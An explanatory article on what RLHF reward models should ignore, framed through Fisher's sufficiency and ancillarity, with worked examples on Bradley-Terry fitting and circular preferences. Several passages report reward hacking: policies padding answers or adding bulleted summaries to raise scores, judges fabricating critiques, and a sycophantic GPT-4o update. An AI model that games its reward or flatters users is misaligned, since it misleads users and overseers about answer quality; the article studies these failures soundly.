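# What a reward model should ignore, in terms of sufficient and ancillary statistics

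## Reward models and the question of what they should ignore

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers of AI systems train it on judgments about which of two answers is better, then use its scores to train a language model, called the policy, or to select among its answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the scores replace human judgment millions of times, the policy tends to produce more of whatever raises them. That includes qualities the developers wanted, such as accuracy, but also ones they did not want, such as length, a confident tone and flattery. Classical statistics has a precise theory of which parts of a data set can be discarded when estimating something, and that theory seems promising for working out which features of an answer a reward model should ignore.

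### From judgments to scores

Reward models are trained on comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on RLHF, gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says vaguely that light interacts with the atmosphere and that it's basically physics. The rater picks the first. Much of the attraction of this method is that raters don't have to write an ideal answer or score either one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a rater who could not choose between a mark of 7.3 and one of 8.1 can still be sure which of two answers is safer or more accurate. Labels can also come from other AI models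 or from automatic checkers.

Turning labels into scores takes an assumption about how judgments depend on scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers A to B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. A neural network can output any real number, positive or negative, so one writes $p = e^r$ and lets the network produce the score $r$:

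$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts a score difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. For a single label the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

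$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose an early version of the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer a score of 1.2 and the vague answer 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the Rayleigh answer with probability 69%. If the rater does, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the rater chooses the vague answer, the loss is $-\ln 0.31$, or about 1.17. The magnitude of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so labels that the model already predicts with confidence hardly change it. Here that magnitude is 0.31 if the rater chooses the Rayleigh answer and 0.69 if the rater chooses the vague one.

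The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, which outputs a single number once the network has processed the whole answer. Lambert notes that developers typically make only one pass through the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.

The formula for comparisons uses only score differences, so adding 10 to both answers' scores changes nothing, and Zhao shows that the same holds for any amount that depends on the prompt alone. A score of 1.2 therefore means only that an answer beats one with 0.4 on the same prompt, not that it is good. More important for what follows, a label does not record why the rater preferred an answer. In Zhao's example, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and prefers a cautious one that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The rater may have chosen it for the caveat, the generally cautious tone, or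 just the greater length. A reward model can separate these explanations only by using other pairs in which the three features do not all favor the same answer. Where the training data contain few such pairs, the weight the model gives each feature is close to a guess.

### From scores to a better-scoring policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy. If a developer then fine-tunes the policy on the selected answers, practitioners call it rejection sampling. Lambert describes a variant that ranks the answers to all prompts in one list, which in one of Lambert's examples selects two answers to one prompt and none to another. This variant depends on how scores compare across prompts, which preference labels don't determine.

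Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to run freely this tends to end in odd text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the same language model as it was before this stage. The objective to maximize is

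$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each answer than the reference did. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that movement. Zhao derives the policy that would maximize this objective exactly:

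$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the best policy is the reference policy tilted towards high scores. The parameter $\beta$ controls how strong the tilt is.

If the reference writes only the two sky answers, equally often, then with $\beta = 1$ the gap of 0.8 makes the Rayleigh answer $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$ times as likely as the vague one, so the policy gives it 69% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $e^{8}$, nearly 3,000, and the policy almost never gives the vague answer. The smaller $\beta$ turns a modest lead among raters into a near-certainty in the policy, which is much less welcome when the gap reflects something other than a better explanation.

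Real training runs only approach this solution. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) uses a fairly typical set-up, with eight answers sampled per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.01. Algorithms of this family compare each answer's score with the average score of the answers to the same prompt, so any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels here too.

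### What counts as a reward model in 2026

The model described so far, a single network that outputs one number, is a scalar reward model. Li and colleagues write that RLHF methods still rely mainly on scalar rewards. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that scalar models lead two standard reward-model benchmarks, though their scores are opaque and prone to surface bias. Two other designs have become common.

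A generative judge is a language model that reads one or more answers, writes an assessment and ends with a verdict or a grade. Readers can inspect its written reasoning, but that reasoning may not be the real reason for the grade. *RubricBench* (2026) warns that such judges often fabricate critiques to justify a biased verdict.

Rubric scoring uses a list of weighted criteria, often written for one particular prompt, and a judge model decides whether the answer meets each one. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on the criteria. If three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and the last, it earns 7 points out of 10. Increasingly, a model also writes the rubric. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a shift from fixed rubrics to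 ones generated automatically for each prompt, and trains its own system both to write criteria and to judge them.

These designs can also be combined. The Chinese company DeepSeek says in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that, for tasks whose results are hard to verify, it replaced scalar reward models with rubric-guided data and a generative judge. The policy network itself serves as the judge.

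Generative judges and rubrics still leave the question of what to ignore. A generative judge can respond to length just as a scalar model can, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some judge models favour longer answers while another favours shorter ones. A rubric criterion such as "states the correct dose" has nothing to do with style, but a judge still has to decide whether an answer meets it, and some criteria are easy to meet for the wrong reason. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary and so passes "well-organized" whatever the content. If that criterion carries 2 points out of 10, the summary is worth 2 points on every prompt whose rubric includes the criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) treats rubric rewards as proxies like any other, and in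 one of its comparisons, judges without the rubric preferred the policy as it was before training.

### How a score that partly tracks length gets exploited

An invented case shows the mechanism. Suppose that raters compared many pairs of cooking answers, and that the longer answer usually won because it included a step the shorter one had left out. The reward model has picked up both the real quality of an answer and its length, so that

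$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.005 \times \text{number of words}$$

The answers in the training data were 30 to 90 words long. Over that range, length can shift a score by at most 0.3, and the reward model agrees well with held-out labels. A user then asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk.

| Answer | Quality | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the time and says to cool the egg in cold water | 3.0 | 30 | 3.15 |
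| Gives the same advice inside a short history of the boiled egg | 2.0 | 330 | 3.65 |

The padded answer is worse but scores 0.5 higher. Best-of-N selection returns it whenever it is among the N candidates and none scores higher. Reinforcement learning also trains the policy to write it more often. If the reference policy writes the padded answer 10% of the time and the short one 90%, the formula for the ideal policy with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the padded answer by $e^{5} \approx 148$, which raises its share from 10% to 94%. The formula includes the KL penalty, but the penalty does little here because padding is ordinary, fluent prose that was already fairly probable under the reference policy.

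This can happen even with a well-trained reward model, because longer answers did tend to be better in the data. Zhao uses a similar example to show how a correlation becomes a target. Flattery can become a target in the same way, and the most public example was probably an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that endorsed almost anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days, although Lambert says in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

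Subtracting the length term works perfectly in the egg example, where we know exactly what quality is and how length affects the score. We have no such formula for real data, and a longer answer is sometimes better. A user who asks for a 500-word essay wants length, and a medical answer that grows by forty words because it now mentions a drug interaction should score higher than before. Statistics has more careful language for saying when a feature can be ignored.

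### Five terms from statistics

A statistic is any quantity that one can compute from the data alone. In twenty tosses of a coin, the number of heads, the longest run of tails and the result of the last toss are all statistics. The word count of an answer is also a statistic, and so is a reward model's score once training has fixed the model.

The target, which statisticians call the parameter of interest, is the unknown quantity we want to learn from the data. For the coin, it might be the chance of heads, which we can't observe directly and have to estimate from the tosses. For a reward model, the target could be what a rater values or how good one particular answer is, and the choice between them matters a good deal.

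A nuisance is something that affects the data but is not what one wants to learn, so what counts as a nuisance depends on the goal. When a person steps on a scale in a winter coat, the reading includes both body weight and the weight of the coat. The coat is a nuisance for someone tracking a diet, but a tailor who wants to know the coat's weight would treat the body as the nuisance.

Two quantities are independent if learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. For example, the result of a coin toss in Oslo and the weather in Lima are independent. In symbols, $P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B)$.

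Conditional independence is the same relation after one has learned some third thing, and it does most of the work in what follows. Take a school with equal numbers of six-year-olds and ten-year-olds. Among the younger children 10% have large feet and 20% read well; among the older ones the figures are 90% and 80%. Within each age group, foot size has nothing to do with reading. Across the whole school, though, 74% of the children with large feet read well, against 26% of those with small feet. Shoe size predicts reading quite strongly until one asks a child's age, and from then on it adds nothing. Statisticians write

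$$P(A, B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)\,P(B \mid C)$$

and say that $A$ and $B$ are independent given $C$. Another way to put it is that age screens off shoe size. Extra knowledge can also work in the opposite direction and create a link. Two separate coin tosses are independent, but once a friend announces that they matched, seeing one coin reveals the other.

Length in the cooking data may be like shoe size, predicting the outcome only because it is correlated with something else. If longer answers won only because they contained the missing step, a reward model that reliably recognizes that step could ignore length and predict just as well. If raters simply enjoyed long answers, length would still help predict their labels even after accounting for everything else, and a model meant to predict the raters' choices would be right to use it.

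Zhao illustrates the risk of getting this wrong with a simplified model. A core feature determines the correct label in every setting, while a shortcut feature agrees with the label at a rate that varies between settings. Once the core feature is known, the shortcut adds no information about the label in any setting. But if the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time in the training data and is easier to learn, a network that relies on it will perform very well in training. In a setting where the agreement falls to 40%, the same network will be right only 40% of the time. Training data from a single setting don't show that the agreement rate varies.

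So a feature can predict good ratings and still be unnecessary, depending on the target and on what other information the reward model has. The remaining question is which changes to an answer should leave its score unchanged, and whether statistical theory can identify them.

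## Sufficiency: what can be discarded without loss

A summary is sufficient if it can replace the data it came from without any loss of information about the target. The idea goes back to the British statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, wrote that "the object of statistical methods is the reduction of data": a few numbers should stand in for a mass of observations and keep, ideally, all the relevant information. Fisher counted information as relevant only if it helps to estimate the unknown quantities in question. A statistic $T$ is then sufficient for a target $\theta$ if no other statistic $U$ from the same sample adds anything about $\theta$ once $T$ is known:

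$$P(U \mid T, \theta) = P(U \mid T)$$

In the language of the shoe-size example, $T$ screens off the rest of the data from the target.

Hodges, in the encyclopedia article *Sufficiency*, explains this with four tosses of a coin whose chance of heads, $p$, is unknown. Six of the 16 possible sequences contain exactly two heads. Each of the six has probability $p^2(1-p)^2$, so given two heads, each has probability 1/6 whatever $p$ is. Learning which one occurred therefore adds no information about $p$. Hodges also gives an argument from Halmos and Savage. A statistician who knows only the number of heads can pick a sequence with that many heads at random and analyze it as if it were the real one. This sequence has the same distribution as the original, so conclusions drawn from it are, on average, just as good.

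### Which data sets can be merged

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing $T$ with every other statistic. The factorization theorem of Fisher and Jerzy Neyman gives an easier test. $T$ is sufficient if the probability of the data $x$ splits into two factors,

$$P(x;\theta) = h(x)\, g(T(x), \theta)$$

where $h$ does not involve the target and $g$ depends on the data only through $T$. For a sequence of $n$ tosses with $k$ heads the probability is $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. This depends on the sequence only through $k$, so the number of heads is sufficient.

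The complete data set is always sufficient too, which is true but not much use. The interesting summary is the coarsest one, the minimal sufficient statistic. It merges two data sets $x$ and $x'$ exactly when the ratio

$$\frac{P(x;\theta)}{P(x';\theta)}$$

is the same for every value of $\theta$. For HHTT and HTHT the ratio is always 1, so they can be merged. For HHHT and HHTT it is $p/(1-p)$, which changes with $p$, so merging them would lose information. This rule reduces the 16 sequences to five groups, one for each possible number of heads. Hodges points out that merging only the six sequences with two heads would leave 11 groups, a summary that is sufficient but not minimal.

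What can be discarded depends on the model. If the coin tended to repeat its last result, HHTT and HTHT would no longer be equally likely, and the order of the tosses would matter. Fisher gives a more drastic example. When measurement errors follow the normal curve with a known spread, the average of the measurements is sufficient for the true value. When they follow another symmetric, single-peaked curve with much heavier tails, the average of 100 measurements is no more accurate than a single measurement, while the median does fairly well. What can be discarded also depends on the target. Fisher notes that an investigator may want only the spread of a population and not its mean, which changes what is relevant.

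Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the model. Akdemir (2025) proves in *Likelihood-Preserving Embeddings for Statistical Inference* that a summary that preserved the likelihoods under every possible model would have to be essentially invertible, so one could reconstruct the data from it and it would discard almost nothing.

### A set of labels or a single answer

For reward models, "the data" can mean two things. If the data are a collection of preference labels and the target is the rater's values, sufficiency concerns which details of the collection make no difference to the fitted scores. If the data are the text of one answer and the target is that answer's quality, sufficiency concerns which details of the text a reward model can ignore when scoring it. Length can be essential to the first problem even when it is irrelevant to the second, so a conclusion about one doesn't carry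 over to the other.

### What the labels say about a rater's values

Suppose a developer decides in advance which answers to a prompt the raters will compare, and how often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each comparison that answer $i$ wins against answer $j$ adds $r_i - \log(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j})$ to the logarithm of the likelihood. Over the whole collection this comes to

$$\log L = \sum_i w_i r_i \;-\; \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\log\left(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}\right)$$

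where $w_i$ is the number of comparisons that answer $i$ won and $m_{ij}$ is the number of times raters compared $i$ with $j$. The second sum depends on the schedule but not on who won. By the factorization theorem, the win totals are therefore sufficient for the scores. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that the best-fitting scores also make each answer's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. One still needs to know the schedule, because three wins against strong answers mean more than three wins against weak ones. The schedule by itself carries no information about the scores (statisticians would call it ancillary), but nobody can interpret the win totals without it.

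Comparing each pair of three answers, A, B and C, once has eight possible outcomes. Six rank the answers, with two wins, one win and none, and each ranking has different win totals. The other two are cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. Every answer has one win in both cycles, so the win totals preserve everything except the direction of a cycle.

Under the model, discarding the direction of the circle loses no information about the scores, because both directions are equally likely whatever the scores are. For example, if the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has probability $0.731 \times 0.731 \times 0.119$, or 6.4%. The reverse circle has probability $0.269 \times 0.269 \times 0.881$, which is also 6.4%.

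More data does not change this. Suppose raters compare each pair 30 times, and A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times and C beats A 20 times. Every answer wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal. The model predicts 50% for every pair despite the 2-to-1 majorities, just as it would if each pair had split 15 to 15.

Among models in which comparisons are independent once the items' strengths are known, the win totals are sufficient only in the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth present this 1963 result of Bühlmann and Huber. Reversing a circle of three comparisons leaves the win totals unchanged. If the win totals are sufficient, the reversal must also leave the likelihood unchanged for all strengths, so the log-odds of the three comparisons must add up to zero around the circle. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.) Log-odds that always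 add up to zero around a circle are differences between scores, which is what the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

The older Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal curve where Bradley–Terry uses the logistic one. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, it gives the first circle a probability of 1.6% and the reverse circle 2.5%, so the direction carries some information about the scores. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data about equally well. But a developer can discard the direction without loss only under Bradley–Terry.

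Reward models do not learn a separate score for each answer. They compute scores from features of the text, and the simplest version, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses as an example, is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same algebra then applies to the weights. Given the list of pairs, the sufficient statistic is the total of each feature in the winning answers minus its total in the losing ones. Take three comparisons of cooking answers:

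| Comparison | Missing step, winner minus loser | Words, winner minus loser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +40 |
| 2 | +1 | −10 |
| 3 | 0 | +30 |
| Total | +2 | +60 |

The labels affect the fit only through the totals of +2 and +60. Length is therefore part of the sufficient statistic whenever it is one of the features, and sufficiency gives no reason to remove it from the training data. If raters respond to length, a model fitted without it will tend to attribute part of its effect to features correlated with it, here the missing step. A developer who wants scores that ignore length may therefore need to include it during fitting to estimate its effect separately. Training a full-sized reward model also changes the features, so in general no short list of totals can replace the labels.

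### What a text says about its quality

When the data are a single answer, the target is that answer's quality. Quality varies from answer to answer, so it is a random quantity like the text itself, rather than a fixed constant such as a rater's weight on accuracy. Chen (2026) gives the matching definition in *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus*. A statistic $S$ of the text $X$ is *adequate* for another random quantity $Q$ if, once $S$ is known, the rest of the text is uninformative about both $Q$ and any unknown parameters. If we treat the relation between texts and quality as known, only the condition on $Q$ remains, and $S$ is a sufficient summary of the text for its quality.

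Let $s(x)$ be such a summary of the text $x$. The expected quality of the answer is then

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid x] = \sum_q q\,P(q \mid x) = \sum_q q\,P(q \mid s(x)) = \mathbb{E}[Q \mid s(x)]$$

A summary of a text is sufficient for quality if, once the summary is known, the full text does not change the probability of any level of quality. Two texts with the same sufficient summary therefore have the same expected quality. If a reward model's score is meant to be the expected quality, it should not change when an edit leaves the summary unchanged.

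Suppose a reward model scores answers about how to boil an egg, and the target is whether a reader who follows the answer gets a firm yolk. Suppose also that this happens 90% of the time if the answer gives the right cooking time and 20% of the time if it doesn't, regardless of the answer's length. Whether the time is right is then a sufficient summary of the answer, so an answer with the right time should score 0.9 with or without a history of the boiled egg.

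As with the missing step in the cooking answers, this works only if the reward model can recognize the right time. Suppose it cannot, and 80% of long answers give the right time but only 50% of short ones do. The chance of a firm yolk is then 76% for a long answer and 55% for a short one, so a model that can measure only length should score long answers higher. Once it can check the time, it should stop favoring long answers.

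The score can also stay the same when the summary changes. An answer that certainly deserves 5 out of 10 has the same expected quality as one that is equally likely to deserve 0 or 10, although the two texts give very different evidence about quality. Expected quality is therefore not a sufficient summary in general. It is sufficient for a yes-or-no target such as the firm yolk, because the expected value is the probability of "yes", which determines the whole distribution.

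These conclusions depend on the target. If quality means how much the reader enjoys the answer, the history of the boiled egg belongs in the summary. Sufficiency alone also doesn't make a network find the coarse summary, because the full text is sufficient too. Some developers therefore add an information-bottleneck penalty on how much of the text the network retains.

### When preferences go in circles

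Hodges warns that a summary that is sufficient under one model can lose much of the information if that model is even slightly wrong. The summary also discards the details needed to test the model. For Bradley–Terry, these include the direction of cycles, such as whether A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse.

Preferences can form a circle without anyone being confused. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The same can happen within one person. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that circles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons, for instance if accuracy decides between A and B but tone decides between C and A.

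It is harder to establish how common circular preferences are. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers, found circles in the judgments of three language models that are now fairly old: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates don't refute the Bradley–Terry model, because noisy judgments produce some circles by chance. Under the model, comparing three equally good answers would produce a circle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25% of the time, and comparing answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would produce one about 13% of the time. A circle that kept the same direction when raters repeated the comparisons would be better evidence against the model. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) developed tests for cyclical preferences and found substantial, previously unnoticed intransitivity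 in real data. They also remark that analysts rarely check the assumption of transitivity.

A circle in raters' preferences can distort the average scores of groups of answers, as well as the predictions for the pairs in the circle. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with answers a and b in one group and c and d in the other. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time. The average log-odds over all pairs with one answer from each group, weighted by how often the policy produces them, favor a and b. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give a and b the lower average, because the fit depends on win totals. With the same weights, a and b win only about 48% of the comparisons between the groups, even though the lopsided result between b and d raises their average log-odds considerably.

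Under a different statistical model, the direction of a circle of preferences can be useful data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines choices made by language models. Pooled over many samples, these choices can form circles that look incoherent, but a statistical model that allows more than one underlying ordering recovered two competing sets of preferences from them.

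Pairwise labels cannot reveal everything about how raters' preferences differ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that, if raters may differ in arbitrary ways, identifying the mix of preferences among them requires rankings of at least three answers. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices also cannot reveal correlated tastes, where a person who likes one answer more than most people do tends to like certain others more too. Choices of the best of three answers can reveal these correlations. In both cases the full set of pairwise labels lacks the information, so no summary of those labels can provide it.

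### What the embedding discards and what no score can express

A reward model can fail to fit its labels for two reasons. The network first turns an answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and may lose a relevant distinction. The final layer then turns the embedding into a single score, and no set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that the errors from these two sources can be separated exactly.

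Let $\bar p$ be the probability, averaged over raters, that one answer beats another. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that look the same after embedding. The excess loss is the amount by which the reward model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that knows $\bar p$ for every pair. For any score $r$ computed from the embedding,

$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\right]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

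Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores, and the averages run over prompts and pairs of answers. The proof starts from the excess loss, which is the average KL divergence between $\bar p$ and the model's prediction $\sigma(\Delta r)$. The ratio $\bar p/\sigma(\Delta r)$ equals $\bar p/\tilde p$ times $\tilde p/\sigma(\Delta r)$, so its logarithm is a sum of two terms. The second term is the same for all pairs with the same embeddings, so averaging over those pairs replaces its weight $\bar p$ with $\tilde p$.

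The embedding loss is zero exactly when the embeddings of two answers contain everything in the texts that helps predict which one raters will prefer, so it measures how far the embedding is from being sufficient for predicting the label. The agreement cost is zero when the log-odds of the preference given the embeddings are a difference between the two answers' scores. A reward model can therefore have a sufficient embedding and still fit badly.

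Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three answers in a circle, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3. Two yes-or-no features describe them: A has only the first, B has only the second and C has both. An embedding that keeps both features distinguishes all three answers. The log-odds around the circle then add up to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08, whereas score differences around any circle add up to zero. The best available fit gives all three the same score. An embedding that keeps only the first feature cannot distinguish A from C. B loses to A two times in three and beats C two times in three, so on average it wins half the time, and the circle disappears from view. The average losses per comparison of two different answers are as follows:

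| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The richer embedding moves the whole loss from one column to the other and leaves the total unchanged.

Dong and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a richer embedding can make the overall fit worse. They prove that lower bounds on the two terms move in opposite directions as the embedding becomes finer. They also ran experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot dialogues. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

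The decomposition doesn't imply such a middle optimum. If the finer embedding contains everything in the coarser one, any score computable from the coarse embedding is also computable from the fine one, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. Opposing lower bounds do not contradict this, since a bound can rise while the total stays the same or falls. The minimum in the experiments must therefore have another cause, perhaps limits on how the scores were fitted or embeddings that did not fully contain one another. The theory does support the claim that better embeddings leave a remainder no score can remove if the raters' pooled preferences contain cycles.

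Scoring several qualities separately does not let a reward model represent circular preferences either. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that such systems still combine their scores into one number for the final decision, which always puts the answers in order. A model that reads two answers together and predicts the winner can represent circular preferences, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ranking 64 answers takes 64 scores from a scalar reward model and 2,016 comparisons from a model that has to compare every pair.

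## Ancillarity: uninformative alone, but not always to be ignored

A statistic is ancillary if its distribution is the same whatever the value of the target. In symbols, $A$ is ancillary for $\theta$ if

$$P(A=a;\theta) = P(A=a) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and } \theta$$

An ancillary statistic on its own therefore gives no reason to prefer one value of the target to another. Suppose a pollster rolls a die to decide whether to call 100 voters or 1,000, then asks them whom they support. The number of calls is ancillary for a candidate's support, because the die has nothing to do with the election. But a reader who sees a result of 52% still needs to know how many people the pollster called to judge how precise that result is.

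Fisher introduced the concept in the 1920s with this use in mind. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he wrote that ancillary statistics reveal nothing about the value of the parameter but "tell us how good an estimate we have made of it", much as the sample size does. When an estimate misses some of the information in the data, an ancillary statistic can recover some or all of it. Lehmann and Scholz, in *Ancillarity*, describe the concept as a kind of mirror image of sufficiency, since one can discard the rest of the data once one has a sufficient statistic, but with an ancillary statistic one draws conclusions from the rest of the data, given the statistic's value.

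A reward model should not necessarily ignore everything that is ancillary. Researchers studying unwanted features usually write about shortcuts, spurious correlations or invariance, and no published paper seems to apply ancillarity to reward models by name. The translation below is therefore a new construction rather than an established result.

### Why "ignore whatever is ancillary" fails

If the target is a rater's values, the rule of ignoring ancillary statistics discards far too much. Developers choose the prompts and answers before the rater sees them, so the probability of any given set of texts does not depend on the rater's values. Anything computed from the texts alone is therefore ancillary, including an answer's length and how flattering it is, but also whether it gives the correct dose of a drug.

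Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs of answers about boiling an egg. In each pair one answer gives the right time, and in 60 pairs that answer is also the longer one. This count of 60 is equally likely whether the rater cares only about accuracy or only about length. The developer can tell the two kinds of rater apart by comparing the labels with the texts, because the raters would choose differently in the other 40 pairs. If the developer discarded everything ancillary, including the texts, only a list of 100 choices, "first" or "second", would remain, and the developer could not tell which kind of rater had made them.

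The same thing happens in regression, where statisticians study how an outcome such as crop yield depends on an input such as fertilizer. Cox (1958) lists the input values as an example of an ancillary statistic in *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*. Aldrich's *Fisher and Regression* traces this reading to Fisher. The amounts of fertilizer on the fields do not by themselves show how fertilizer affects yield, but an analyst needs them to estimate the effect.

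The texts stop being ancillary if earlier labels affect which texts are chosen. This is common, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists adaptive collection among the statistical difficulties of preference data. If raters in one round favor long answers, a policy trained on their labels will write longer answers for the next round, and the average length in that round becomes evidence about the raters. But if the raters favored accuracy, average accuracy would become evidence about them in the same way, so the rule still can't separate length from correctness.

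If the target is instead the quality of a single answer, length is ancillary only if it has the same distribution at every level of quality, which it usually doesn't. In the earlier egg example, a reader got a firm yolk from 76% of long answers and 55% of short ones. If half of all answers are long, then 58% of the answers that succeed are long, against 35% of those that fail, so length is not ancillary. Length is still redundant for a reward model that can check the cooking time, because the time screens it off, but the rule gives no reason to ignore length.

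A developer could make length ancillary by changing the pool of answers. If every answer gets a padded copy of equal quality, half of the answers at each level of quality are padded, so padding alone no longer predicts quality. Whether a feature is ancillary therefore depends partly on the pool. The developer still can't assume that an ancillary feature is irrelevant, because it may matter in combination with another feature, as agreement with the user can.

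### Conditioning on an ancillary statistic

Statisticians who follow Fisher condition on an ancillary statistic instead of deleting it. That is, they judge the data by comparison with other data sets that have the same value of the statistic. This is called the conditionality principle.

A simple case is a measuring device whose error is equally likely to be anything up to half a unit in either direction. Each measurement then has a uniform distribution of width one, centered on the true value $\theta$. Fraser (2004), in *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference*, analyzes two such measurements, an example from a 1939 paper by Welch. Changing $\theta$ shifts both measurements by the same amount without changing their range $R$, the distance between them, so $R$ is ancillary. But $\theta$ is within 0.5 of both measurements, so it must lie between the larger one minus 0.5 and the smaller one plus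 0.5, an interval of length $1-R$ around their midpoint.

| Measurements | Midpoint | Range | Possible values of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 and 10.9 | 10.45 | 0.9 | 10.4 to 10.5 |
| 10.4 and 10.5 | 10.45 | 0.1 | 10.0 to 10.9 |

The measurements that disagree more locate $\theta$ nine times as precisely. Someone who kept only the midpoint would have to report the same precision in both cases. The interval from 0.25 below the midpoint to 0.25 above it contains $\theta$ 75% of the time overall, but it always contains $\theta$ when the range is 0.9 and does so only 56% of the time when the range is 0.1. *Some Examples of Ancillary Statistics and Their Properties* (Buehler, 1979) lists many models in which the ancillary statistic determines the precision of the estimate.

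Welch used the example to argue against conditioning. A method that only has to be right 75% of the time overall can give shorter intervals on average than one that has to be right 75% of the time at every value of $R$. Fraser shows that the intervals that are shortest on average contain every possible value of $\theta$ when $R$ is above about 0.13 and are empty otherwise. A quarter of the intervals are therefore empty and certain to be wrong. Fraser reasonably takes this as an argument against judging methods by their average length.

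Cox's better-known example replaces the range with a coin toss that decides which of two instruments takes a single measurement. In Fraser's version the instruments have standard deviations of 100 and 1, so the usual 95% intervals are ±196 for the poor instrument and ±1.96 for the good one. Using ±164 and ±5 instead reduces the average length. The intervals are then right 90% of the time with the poor instrument and almost always with the good one, which still averages 95%. Cox accepted this kind of trade for someone who cares only about a rule's long-run record, but called it "surely no good" for learning from the data at hand. If the coin chose the poor instrument, the good instrument's higher coverage doesn't make the interval for that reading any more reliable.

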